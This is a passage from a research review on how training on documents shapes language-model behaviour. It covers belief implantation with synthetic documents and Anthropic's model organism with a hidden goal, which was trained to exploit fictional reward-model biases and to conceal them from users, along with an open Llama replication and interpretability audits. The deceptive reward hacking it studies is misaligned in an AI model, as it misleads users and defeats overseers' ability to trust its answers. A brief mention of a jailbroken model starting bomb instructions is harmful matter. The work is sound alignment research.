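Suppose a model has only two weights, the step size is 0.1, and a definition has gradient $(1, 2)$. If the question's gradient is $(2, 1)$, the product is $1 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 = 4$, and training on the definition lowers the question's loss by about 0.4. If the question's gradient is $(2, -1)$, the product is zero, so the model learns the definition equally well but its answer to the question doesn't improve. If the question's gradient is $(1, -2)$, the product is $-3$, and learning the definition makes the answer worse.

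Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage aligns the gradients of reliable definitions with those of their questions. They tested this on a model that had finished only the first stage, computing its gradients for second-stage definitions and questions it had never seen. The two gradients pointed in more similar directions when the definition carried the reliable tag, so the first stage had already prepared the model to learn more from definitions with that tag.

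That measurement places at least part of the effect in the training step, but it nearly restates the result, because if training on a definition improves the answers to related questions, the two gradients must on the whole be aligned. It doesn't explain why the first stage aligns them. Training with small batches is known to favor weights at which the gradients of different batches agree, and one proposal is that this tendency produces the alignment. The tendency weakens as batches grow. The effect of the tags also weakened with larger batches, and it practically disappeared when each step used all the data. But the models trained with large batches also did worse on everything else, so the researchers could not attribute the change to this tendency.

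Alignment and retrieval can also work together. A training step may store a reliable definition where the model will later retrieve it. In that case, the selection happens during training, although the retrieval happens when the model answers.

### Linking whatever occurs together

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, studied a case simple enough to work out mathematically. A model trained on the sentences "Alice lives in Paris", "Alice speaks French" and "Raul lives in Paris" may generalize to "Raul speaks French". But if the second sentence is "Alice codes in Java", the model may generalize just as readily to "Raul codes in Java".

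The researchers first tested this on five language models with seven to nine billion weights, using people with invented names. For a fifth of the people, the training data gave both a fact and its implication, and for the rest it gave only the fact. For real pairs of cities and languages, all five models ranked the correct language at or very near the top of ten candidate answers. They also learned many arbitrary links, though less reliably. When an invented link connected countries to programming languages, Llama-3 ranked the implied answer an average of 0.77 places from the top, compared with 4.5 for random ordering. Qwen-2 averaged 3.63 on the same link and 4.55 when the researchers paired cities with the wrong languages, so it showed little or no sign of learning either link.

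To explain the effect, Huang and colleagues studied a transformer with a single attention layer, which multiplies its input by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. Theorists often merge the two matrices into one, since the merged version can compute the same functions given enough inner dimensions. They trained both versions on 80 subjects and 20 pairs, each made up of a fact and its implication. For each pair, one subject appeared with both the fact and the implication, and three with only the fact. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices predicted the missing implications.

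The two versions differ in which solution training tends to reach when many fit the data. A simplified example with two people shows why. In the matrix below, the columns stand for Alice and Raul, and the rows stand for the answers Paris and French. Each entry is the model's score for an answer for a person. The training data does not determine $x$, Raul's score for French.

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

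With a merged matrix, training tends toward the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here that is $\sqrt{3 + x^2}$, which is smallest at $x = 0$, so the model learns nothing about Raul's language. With separate matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$, training tends to keep the entries of both small, which favors a product with a small nuclear norm:

$$\|W\|_* = \min_{W = W_O W_V^\top} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|W_O\|_F^2 + \|W_V\|_F^2\right).$$

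The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of the separate patterns that make it up. For this matrix, the norm is about 2.24 at $x = 0$ and reaches its minimum of exactly 2 at $x = 1$. If Raul's column is a copy of Alice's, the two matrices have only one pattern to store, so filling in "French" for Raul gives a smaller norm than leaving it out.

For the full one-layer model, Huang and colleagues proved that the correct implication beats every alternative by a margin of at least

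$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\ 1\right\},$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ is the number of subjects per pair that appear with both fact and implication, and $m_{\text{test}}$ is the number that appear with only the fact. With one and three, as in their experiment, the bound is about 0.58, while the answers in the training data have a margin of at least 1. A single subject with both is enough to make the margin positive. The merged matrix gives a margin of zero over the other implications, however many such subjects there are.

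The proof does not depend on what "Paris" or "French" means. Replacing "French" with "Java" leaves the matrix unchanged, so the same process produces both the correct inference and the false one. In this model, the link forms entirely during training. The trained weights connect Raul directly to French, and the model does not look up where he lives when it answers.

A large model has many layers and could still do that lookup. The proof also assumes a simplified form of attention that stays fixed during training, and requires at least one subject that appears with both the fact and the implication. The demonstrations for other chatbots played a similar role in the chatbot experiments. If the same process explains the smaller effect of descriptions alone, pretraining must have supplied the pairs of descriptions and behavior, perhaps through the many texts that describe a character and then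 show how the character behaves.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, provide evidence from larger models that pretraining matters in this way. They assigned an arbitrary animal to each continent, trained models on examples such as Paris and "crab" without mentioning continents, and tested whether the models gave the same animal for Munich. Across 70 such relations, they compared accuracy on the held-out cases with how well a linear probe could read the original relation, here the continent, before finetuning. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 within each of 11 models, and it remained at 0.70 or more after they controlled for factors including how well the model could recall the original facts. Models seem to generalize a new label most easily across things that pretraining has already grouped along a few directions. The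 study is correlational, since the researchers did not alter how readable a relation was, but it suggests that recall alone is a poor guide to whether a model can generalize from a fact.

### When the source makes little difference

In his primer, Evans lists source reliability as an example of out-of-context reasoning, based on the experiments with tags. Slocum and colleagues looked for the same effect in synthetic documents and found almost none. They rewrote their documents about false facts to use well-known people and institutions as sources, believable invented ones, or no affiliations at all, and the resulting models accepted the facts to about the same degree. Replacing technical language with everyday language made models accept the facts less on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

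A likely reason for the difference between the two studies is that the tags had a perfect track record, which the model could use to lower its loss in the first stage of training. Slocum and colleagues never trained their model on data in which famous institutions were right and obscure ones wrong, so any preference for famous ones had to come from pretraining, where a famous name may be a poor guide to which statements help predict other text. Model size does not explain the difference, because Slocum and colleagues used a model with 70 billion weights, and larger models had responded more to the tags.

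The amount of text also differed. The model in the tag experiments learned each alias from a one-line definition, whereas Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents that all supported the same claim. When so many documents agree, a source's reputation may have little further effect. Their experiment also compared separate models, each trained on one version of the documents, whereas the tag experiments compared tags within a single model. To find out which difference matters, researchers could first train a model on data in which one newspaper is consistently right and another consistently wrong, and then attribute a few documents about a new claim to each.

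Models do respond to sources named in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that they prefer more credible sources when two claims conflict. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned 45–88% of correct trivia answers in seven of eight models. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that two models moved toward a predictor's answer even when the prompt gave its accuracy as 0%. If a model answered by recalling whole documents, including their sources, we might expect the same deference after document training. Slocum and colleagues found almost none, which suggests that the model retains the claim without much connection to its source.

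Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The model could recognize the documents as false when asked about them, but training on them still implanted the more plausible claims about as well as training without the warning. The warning weakened the model's belief only in claims that plainly contradicted basic knowledge.

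Only an instruction to pretend prevented the effect completely. The researchers trained the model on chats in which the system prompt (text that sets up the conversation) listed the facts, labeled them false, and told the model to act as if they were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer accepted the facts. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had changed a role the model was playing without changing its ordinary answers. But since the prompt contained the facts, the model could also have read the required answers there, with little need to store anything. That cannot be the whole explanation, because another version of the warning also summarized the false facts at the top of each document, and the model still absorbed the plausible ones. The same instruction to pretend was less effective at the top of documents than in chats.

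## A model trained on documents about reward-model biases

To tell whether a model uses a description while it answers, researchers have to find features that represent the description and trace their influence on particular words of the reply. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on documents about the biases of reward models (RMs), which score answers during post-training. They could examine a commercial model's activations directly because they work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

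### Documents first, rewards second

Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others at Anthropic built this test model with a hidden goal. They began with documents set in an invented world, where researchers at Oxford University had found that reward models favor answers with certain odd and unrelated properties. There, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate did not belong, to poems followed by a verse about the poem itself, and to answers on legal topics that told the user to call 9-1-1. Haiku was trained on these documents in the same way as on web text, and none of them were formatted as chats.

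In post-training, the team used supervised examples and reinforcement learning to train the model to write what a biased reward model would favor. This training covered most of the biases, including the one about chocolate, so the model had both descriptions and demonstrations of them. It had only descriptions of the few biases the team held out, which included the verse about the poem and the advice to call 9-1-1. The team also penalized the model for mentioning the biases, which taught it not to disclose them when users asked.

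During post-training, the model became more likely to act on the trained biases, the held-out ones, and new biases that appeared only in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models instead of a list of habits. The model added a verse about the poem more often as it was rewarded for acting on other biases. The idea must have come from the documents, since no training example contained such a verse. Similarly, in the chatbot experiments, demonstrations for some chatbots made the model follow the descriptions of others more often.

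The descriptions are also less directly linked to behavior here than they were for Pangolin. "Pangolin answers in German" describes a character's own behavior, but "RMs favor chocolate" describes reward models' preferences. It leads the Assistant to put chocolate in the soup only if the Assistant tries to give RMs what they favor, and post-training rewarded the model for doing that. The model is therefore good evidence about how descriptions and rewards combine, but not about what the descriptions would have done alone.

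### Tracing a reply through the network

Models like Haiku have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token using many artificial neurons. A single neuron is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder can split activations into clearer features, but it doesn't show how the network computes one feature from another.

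A transcoder addresses this by imitating the MLP. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, compute the features' strengths $a^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, as

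$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $x^{\ell}$ stands for the activations at that layer and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ determines what each feature responds to, and the matrices $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ determine what it contributes to each later layer. Training penalizes both errors in the prediction and the number and strength of active features.

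When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with a transcoder of 10 million features, the most likely next token stayed the same in only about half of their test cases. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder misses, as an "error node", and keep the original model's attention patterns. The result matches the original model exactly, but only because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the error nodes contain whatever the transcoder fails to capture.

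With attention fixed, the direct influence of one active feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ becomes a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the first feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the connections between them on this prompt. A feature with strength 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the later feature's input, and the later feature becomes active if its contributions add up to more than its threshold. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows that run from the words of the prompt, through the features, to one word of the reply. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the least influential ones and group features with similar meanings by hand.

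Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the method with ordinary Haiku, which completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated features for California, its completion changed to "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct arrow from Dallas to "Austin", so the model used both the two-step route through Texas and a shortcut.

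For the model with the hidden goal, the researchers trained a new transcoder with 10 million features. They normally train Haiku's transcoders on a mixture of pretraining text and post-training data, but they trained this one only on pretraining text, including the documents about the Oxford study, with no chats or demonstrations of biased answers. The transcoder therefore learned its features only from the model's processing of documents, so a feature that was also active in a chat could link that chat to documents the model was trained on.

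### A feature for the Oxford study

In document text, one feature responded almost exclusively to passages that mentioned the Oxford study or the biases it reported. Lindsey and colleagues then gave the model 100 short questions and statements in chat format, each as a user's message followed by the start of the Assistant's turn. The feature was active in all 100. Without the chat format, it was active for only one of them, "Write a poem about a rainy day in Paris", and one of the biases concerns poems.

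The researchers found five more features that seemed related to RM biases, though the passages that activated them most strongly were harder to interpret. They chose these features partly because the features promote words connected with particular biases, such as words about voting, calling 9-1-1, safe drinking water or countries' populations. Some of the passages also mentioned RM biases, and the main feature had strong arrows to these features in the attribution graphs. The table gives the share of prompts on which each feature was active.

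| Feature | With chat format | Without chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Main RM-bias feature | 100% | 1% |
| Further feature 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Further feature 2 | 19% | 1% |
| Further feature 3 | 68% | 0% |
| Further feature 4 | 92% | 0% |
| Further feature 5 | 100% | 3% |

Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to represent its goal only in relevant conversations, and were surprised to find these features active in conversations on any topic. The comparison shows that the chat format activates them, since the questions were otherwise the same. The five additional features add less evidence than they appear to in the table, because the researchers selected them partly for their connection to a feature that is active in every chat.

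The main feature might respond to any text involving an AI assistant, including a chat, because the transcoder learned it from documents about RMs, which are also about training AI assistants. It might also respond to the chat format by accident, since the transcoder never trained on chats and nothing in its training discouraged this. A good control would be to apply the same transcoder to a version of Haiku that was never trained on the documents. If the feature were active in all of that model's chats too, its activity would be little evidence about the Oxford study. Without this control, the best evidence that the feature matters comes from suppressing it.

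### From the prompt to the biased reply

When a user asked for a one-line poem, the model wrote one that began "Roses are red", then added four lines about the pleasure of writing verse. It added a verse like this about 85% of the time, although post-training had never rewarded it for that. Lindsey and colleagues drew the attribution graph for "And", the first word of the extra verse. Features for the chat format and for AI activated the RM-bias features, while the request activated features for poetry. The RM-bias and poetry features together activated features for adding a note to a text that already seems finished, and some of those features promoted "And now".

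The researchers then suppressed the RM-bias features and measured how likely the model was to add the verse after the first poem ended. The probability fell from about 48% to about 12%. The model would now usually stop there, because the probability of the marker that opens the user's next turn rose from 23% to 73%.

In the next example, the user asked for some top law schools. The model listed five, praised their faculty and job placement rates, and then changed the subject. In 50 continuations from that point, it told the user to call 9-1-1 in 42% and to vote in 56%. The documents linked 9-1-1 to legal topics and voting to political discussions, so the model applied the voting bias more widely than they described. Post-training had rewarded advice to vote but not advice to call 9-1-1.

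The graph resembles the one for the poem, with features for law in place of features for poetry. The chat format again activated the RM-bias features. Together with the law features, these activated features for reporting something to the authorities, for encouraging people to vote, and for openings such as "Remember" and "By the way". Before the RM-bias features were suppressed, 49 of 50 continuations contained advice about 9-1-1 or voting. With them suppressed, three of 50 new continuations mentioned 9-1-1 and none mentioned voting.

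These two graphs show how a feature that is always active can contribute to behavior that appears only in some conversations. The RM-bias features are active in both cases, so they can't by themselves determine whether the model writes a verse or recommends calling 9-1-1. That depends on whether the poetry or law features are active, and the next features in the graph respond to the combination of these with the RM-bias features. The connection between law and 9-1-1 must then be in the weights that these combined signals pass through. The model presumably learned that connection from the documents, since post-training never rewarded it.

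### A shortcut to chocolate

The third example concerns a bias that post-training did reward. When a user asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate". The RM-bias features promoted this answer both directly and through features for baking ingredients, but their influence in the graph was weak. Other features, including those for herbs and aromatics, had a stronger influence. These features respond to recipes that have nothing to do with chocolate, yet in this model they directly promoted the word "chocolate".

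Lindsey and colleagues conclude that post-training created a "hardwired" tendency to mention chocolate whenever the subject is food, alongside the route through the RM-bias features. This fits the account that a model works out consequences during training. But the model had also been shown examples that mention chocolate and rewarded for mentioning it, so the habit may not come from the documents at all.

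Before steering, "Chocolate" had a probability of 49% and "Vegetables" 11%. When the researchers steered against the RM-bias features, "Vegetables" became the most likely answer at 38%, and "Chocolate" fell out of the top six. This effect was large for a route that looked weak in the graph. Either the steering did much more than remove the features' normal contribution, or that contribution was larger than the graph showed.

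There is some reason to doubt that the graph is accurate. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a tiny hand-built network. The network took four inputs and checked whether the first two differed and the last two also differed. Its first layer compared the inputs within each pair, and its second layer combined the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly without using any features in the second layer. It represented the inputs as leading directly to the final answer, leaving out the intermediate comparisons.

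The penalty on active features encourages this kind of shortcut. Once a feature is active in an early layer, letting it contribute to later layers adds little to the penalty. If it contributes equally to nine layers, the length used to calculate the output-dependent part of the penalty is only $\sqrt{9} = 3$ times as great as for one layer. Nine separate features would incur about nine times the penalty of one. In GPT-2, a small language model, the cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, whereas transcoders that worked on one layer at a time spread their features evenly.

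The direct arrow from herbs to chocolate could therefore omit intermediate steps, some of which could involve RM biases. This is only a possibility, because nobody knows the true steps in a large model and the critique did not examine this model. Retraining the model on chocolate demonstrations without the documents would be a better test than examining the graph more closely. If the shortcut still appeared, it would not depend on the description.

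### How far to trust the graphs and the suppression

In the poem and law-school examples, Lindsey and colleagues set the RM-bias features to minus ten times their original strength, which changes them eleven times as much as setting them to zero would. Ameisen and colleagues often need negative values to change a model's output noticeably. They suspect that their features capture only part of the mechanism, so setting them to zero leaves the rest working. That is plausible, but it means the fall from 48% to 12% does not measure how much of the behavior the features normally cause.

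The researchers also typically try the intervention at several layers and use the one with the largest effect, which makes high figures even more likely. Their method of intervening automatically causes some of the changes inside the model. In the law-school example, the features for voting, for reporting to the authorities and for openings such as "Remember" fell to less than a tenth of their former strength, while the law features kept 98% of theirs. These results agree with the graph, but Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the final output as more important evidence.

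After the steering, the model stopped at the end of its poem or recommended vegetables for soup, much as an ordinary assistant would, so it is unlikely that the steering simply damaged the model. Steering against random features by the same amount would show how specific the effect is. Even without that comparison, the results are good evidence that the RM-bias features contribute to the behavior, and weaker evidence about how much they contribute.

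Attribution graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph may show that it copied the letter from the right option, but not how it identified that option as correct. Holding attention fixed can also change the result of an intervention. In another case study, a disguised request had led Haiku to start giving instructions for making a bomb. Lindsey and colleagues switched off features that mark the start of a new sentence. The model refused directly when attention was held fixed, but kept complying when attention could change in response. In the model with the hidden goal, the documents might likewise have changed what the Assistant attends to, and the graphs would not show it.

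The graphs include only active features, so they are also poorly suited to explaining why something does *not* happen, such as why this model's answers omit RM biases when someone asks about them. Labeling the features by hand is slow, though *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way to automate it.

The published examples are the successful ones. Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried across all their case studies. They present their examples as proof that particular mechanisms exist, without claiming that they operate everywhere. Three replies can show that one model sometimes acts through features related to a description, but not what share of its biased replies arise this way.

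### Did the Assistant absorb the description?

Lindsey and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the model's representation of RM biases was "absorbed" into the Assistant. On this reading, the model retrieves the concept of RM biases whenever it writes the Assistant's lines, and the conversation's topic determines which bias it acts on. This combines two of the candidate mechanisms. The model retrieves something about the description while answering, as the retrieval account predicts, but the presence of the Assistant, rather than a relevant request, triggers the retrieval.

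The evidence supports a link with chats more firmly than a link with the Assistant as a character. All 100 chat prompts contained both the usual layout and the usual character, and the graphs put features for "Assistant", "Human" and "AI" into a single group. To separate the two, researchers could keep the chat layout but have the model play someone else, such as a rude shopkeeper, and also put the Assistant into a short story with no chat markers. If the features were active in the story but inactive for the shopkeeper, the Assistant would be the better explanation. The opposite result would mean the model had learned something about conversations in general.

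The features also differ from what one would expect of a changed character. The main feature represents a subject, the biases in the Oxford study, rather than a trait such as sycophancy. A character can know about a subject without wanting to act on it, and none of the labeled groups in the three graphs represents a wish to please. The researchers infer the goal from the model's behavior and how the team trained it.

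The features partly resemble the constant vector found in several finetuned models. A feature that is active in every chat adds a vector to the activations whatever the user asks, and if the feature's strength varied little, that vector would be nearly constant within chats. The poem and law-school graphs suggest how such a vector could still produce conditional behavior, because later features respond to it only in combination with poetry or law.

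This model is an unusual case for studying recall because it was penalized for mentioning the biases, which made its answers an unreliable guide to what it had retained. Its features provide evidence that the information was still there, but an active feature for "RM biases" does not show that the model retrieved the specific statement that RMs favor chocolate.

It is not known whether the model believes the Oxford study is real. A feature for the study could be active whether the model treats it as real research or as a fiction it was rewarded for acting out, and in either case the model would write the same verse after the same poem. A side-by-side test or a truth probe might distinguish the two cases, though the penalty would complicate the side-by-side test because the model may have learned to avoid the subject altogether.

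### When the link formed

Lindsey and colleagues think the link between RM biases and the Assistant most likely formed during post-training, and that tying the two together was the simplest way for the model to learn to satisfy the biases. This could have happened because post-training rewarded biased answers about recipes, politics and many other subjects. Features for the chat format were active in all of those conversations, while features for food were active in only some. If each rewarded answer strengthened the connections from active features to the RM-bias features, the connection from the chat format would have grown the most.

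Ordinary Haiku provides some support for this guess. It has features for declining to answer, which the chat format activates by default and familiar names suppress. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku answers that it can't find a record of him, but when it completes a sentence about Batkin outside a chat, it fills in pickleball. Haiku also has features for harmful requests, which are active mainly in chats and draw on many features for harmful content in ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues believe that post-training assembled these from concepts the model had learned earlier. Post-training therefore seems to tie existing concepts to the chat format regularly.

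But the documents could have started the link. Text about how RMs score AI assistants could lead a model to associate the two before it receives any reward, and post-training may only have strengthened that association. The published graphs can't show which happened, because the researchers examined the model only after both stages.

Comparing ordinary Haiku with a model trained only on the documents, one given only the post-training, and one given both would help show whether the documents alone created the link. If they did, the RM-bias features should already be active in the documents-only model's chats, whether or not it acts on the biases. If post-training was necessary, the features in that model should respond only to text about RMs. The model given only the post-training should recommend chocolate, but it shouldn't recommend calling 9-1-1 after a list of law schools. Outsiders can't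 run these comparisons on Haiku because its weights are private, but they can study the open version of the model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

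## The reward-model-bias experiment repeated in an open model

To find out what the documents contributed to Haiku's behavior, researchers need to examine the model after each stage of training. Sheshadri and colleagues made this possible by repeating the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with public weights. They trained it on the same documents about the Oxford study, then on biased replies, and released the resulting models. In their comparison, the post-training method determined whether the model became more or less likely to act on biases that appeared only in the documents.

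### Turning the documents into demonstrations

The documents describe 52 biases, and Llama, like Haiku, trained on them as plain text. Each stage of training had its own low-rank adapter, and the earlier adapters stayed frozen. After two stages, a weight matrix $W$ has become

$$W + B_1 A_1 + B_2 A_2,$$

where $B_1 A_1$ comes from the documents and $B_2 A_2$ from post-training.

To get examples of biased replies for post-training, the researchers had the document-trained model write six replies to each prompt. For four of these, they instructed it to maximize its reward-model score and wrote the start of its reply, which was the opening of a plan to exploit the biases from the Oxford study. Neither the instruction nor the opening listed the biases, so the model had to recall them. For the other two replies, the model received only the user's prompt, and it exploited the biases less successfully.

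That difference fits the retrieval account, which predicts that prompting a model to recall a description will strengthen its effect. But the instruction also gave the model a goal, which may have mattered as much as the reminder. The model also wrote out its plan before replying, so the description could affect the reply through the written plan, as happened when GPT-3 restated a chatbot's task before doing it. The researchers removed the plans before using the replies for training.

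A classifier then counted the biases that were both relevant to a reply and present in it. For each prompt, the team paired the two replies that had the highest counts with the two that had the lowest. To hold out five biases, they removed every example in which the classifier found any of the five relevant or present.

The main version of the model learned from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. For a better reply $y^+$ and a worse reply $y^-$, the standard loss is

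$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability under the model in training, $p_0$ is the probability before this stage, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. Another version used supervised finetuning (SFT), which trained the model to imitate the high-scoring replies without comparing them with anything.

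Sheshadri and colleagues tested five trained biases and the five held-out ones, using 100 requests for each bias. Claude wrote the requests so that acting on the bias would look strange. For the bias toward chocolate, a suitable request would be for a hummus recipe.

The DPO model acted on both the trained and the held-out biases much more often than the model trained only on documents. The SFT model acted on the trained biases more often than the documents-only model, but on the held-out biases less often.

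SFT could lower the rate only if the documents-only model already followed the held-out biases in some of its replies. The documents may not have caused all of those replies, because several of the 52 biases favor things an assistant might do anyway, and others penalize something, so a model can satisfy them by leaving it out. The rate in untrained Llama is the right baseline for judging the effect of the documents alone.

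### Why imitation might suppress a described behavior

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the SFT result came from a flaw in how they filtered the examples. Their classifier may have been better at detecting replies that contained a held-out bias than replies where the bias was relevant but absent.

Suppose one held-out bias favors poems that end with a verse about the poem, and the document-trained model adds such a verse to 30 of 100 poems. The filter removes all 30. It should also remove the other 70, because the bias is relevant to every poem, but it misses ten. The ten poems left in the training data all lack the extra verse, so a model that imitates them learns to leave it out, although the researchers intended the data not to affect this behavior.

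DPO would largely avoid this problem. If neither poem in a pair has the extra verse, its absence doesn't distinguish the better reply from the worse one, so its effects on the two terms in the loss roughly cancel. The replies still differ in how many other biases they contain, so the model can learn to exploit whatever biases are relevant, including the held-out ones.

This explanation is plausible, but the team offers it only as a possibility. If it is right, SFT should suppress a held-out bias most when the filter often fails to detect that the bias is relevant, which someone could check by hand. Further training on ordinary chats might also weaken the effect of the documents. Finetuning the documents-only model on replies that contain no biases would show how much of the drop comes from further training alone.

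Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku linked RM biases to chats because this was the simplest way to satisfy many of them at once. But the SFT model also trained on replies full of different biases, and it did not generalize to the held-out ones. Either the leftover examples counteracted the link, or a model forms it only when training compares better and worse replies. Haiku's post-training included such comparisons, since reinforcement learning favors higher-scoring replies over lower-scoring ones.

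As with Haiku, the experiments don't include a model that received only the post-training. Training the original Llama on the same pairs would produce one. A rougher test that takes less compute would be to subtract the documents' adapter, $B_1 A_1$, from the DPO model and see which biases remain.

After DPO, the model could still state what it had learned from the documents. In one conversation, it gave the efficiency of photosynthesis as both 3.5% and odds of 1:28. When the user asked about this habit, the model attributed it to biases in reward models and cited the Oxford study as real research, which shows that it recalled the documents' claims and perhaps endorsed them. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) found that an added adapter could often name the fictional bias behind the final model's replies, even though the adapter had not been trained on the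 biases. It flagged 96.6% of the biased replies, compared with 46.1% for untrained Llama.

### Feature 30277

Lindsey and colleagues trained a new transcoder for Haiku on text that included the documents, so it could develop a feature specifically for the Oxford study. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) that the company Goodfire had trained on the original Llama. This SAE had no features made for the documents, and they wanted to see whether it could reveal anything about the model's hidden goal.

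They summed each feature's activation at the token that introduces the Assistant's turn, across all the prompts in the DPO data, and inspected the 20 features with the highest totals. One of them, number 30277, was also active at the points in the replies where the model applied a bias. It was active when the model put a country's population in parentheses, wrote unnecessary decimals, recommended a movie or urged the user to vote. In the training documents, it was active on mentions of the Oxford study and descriptions of each bias.

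The team concludes that the model has learned a common mechanism for these behaviors and has connected them internally to the documents. However, in the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and also to text about machine learning. Since the documents are about machine learning, the feature would probably respond to many of them even in a model never trained on them. Its response to decimals and population figures might also carry over from the original model. The movie recommendations and the advice to vote are harder to explain this way, so they are the best evidence that training changed what the feature does.

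An SAE trained on the original model can also misrepresent a new concept. If further training adds a new direction to the model's activations, the SAE can only represent it using the directions it already has. Feature 30277 might be the closest match to something the SAE has no feature for. In that case, its activity would still show that training changed the activations at these points, but we could infer little about the change from the feature's earlier meaning.

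Sheshadri and colleagues do not report suppressing the feature, so they have not shown that it contributes to the biased replies. Something else in the model might produce the bias, and the feature might only respond to the odd text that results. Activations at one token can influence only later tokens. If the feature first becomes active on the word "vote", it can't have caused the model to write that word, though it could affect the rest of the sentence. Its activity at the start of the Assistant's turn comes early enough to be a cause. But features that respond to the start of any reply would also have ranked highly there, in the original Llama as much as in this model.

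One useful experiment would be to run the biased replies through untrained Llama. If feature 30277 responded to the same words, it would be detecting something about the text regardless of the training. A second would be to suppress the feature in the DPO model and compare the effect on held-out biases with the effect of suppressing a random feature.

### Whose preference the model follows

A model that acts on held-out biases may have learned to please reward models in general, or only to do the things listed in the documents. To find out which, Sheshadri and colleagues tested preferences that appeared in neither the documents nor the examples. They put several news articles in the prompt, one of which mentioned a preference, such as a liking for bullet points. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the reply followed the preference. In some prompts the preference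 belonged to reward models, and in others to someone else, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer.

The gap between following reward models' preferences and following other people's grew by 11 percentage points in Haiku over training. It grew only slightly in Llama, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. This is some evidence that Haiku learned to favor whatever reward models favor, but there is little evidence that Llama did. Llama may have learned something narrower, such as acting on anything the documents list as a bias, which would be enough to explain its results on the held-out biases. It may also have been worse than Haiku at using a passing remark in one article to answer a question about another.

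In an independent analysis, *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend began each prompt by stating that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers prefer a certain feature, such as bullet points or hedging language, and then asked an unrelated question. Five preferences, three questions and 50 replies to each combination gave 750 replies per group. The model appeared to follow the stated preference in 80.0% of replies when it was attributed to reward models, 80.0% when it was attributed to peer reviewers and 78.4% when it was attributed to general readers.

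The method was too weak to establish that the model treats reward models like anyone else, although these figures seem to show it. Hoffend used simple text searches to judge whether a reply complied. A reply counted as using bullet points if it had more than three line breaks, and as hedging if it contained a word such as "might". It counted as mentioning a historical figure if it contained the digits "18", so a bread recipe with an oven temperature of 180°C would count. Hoffend did not measure how often replies pass these searches when no preference is stated, and did not run the test on untrained Llama.

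The totals look suspicious. Each preference accounts for 150 of the 750 replies, so if every reply matched the search for four of the preferences and none matched for the fifth, the total would be exactly 600, or 80.0%, which is the figure for both reward models and peer reviewers. If this is what happened, only one preference could show a difference. An 11-point gap on that preference would change the overall rate by just 2.2 points, so the comparison would have missed an effect as large as Haiku's.

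Hoffend's code also gives the model each prompt as plain text, without chat-format markers. In Haiku, the RM-bias features were active in every chat but almost never outside the chat format. If the same is true of Llama, the test may have left out the condition in which reward models are most relevant to its behavior. A better design would use conflicting preferences, as OpenAI did in the later experiments on graders.

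### The same behavior from documents or from demonstrations

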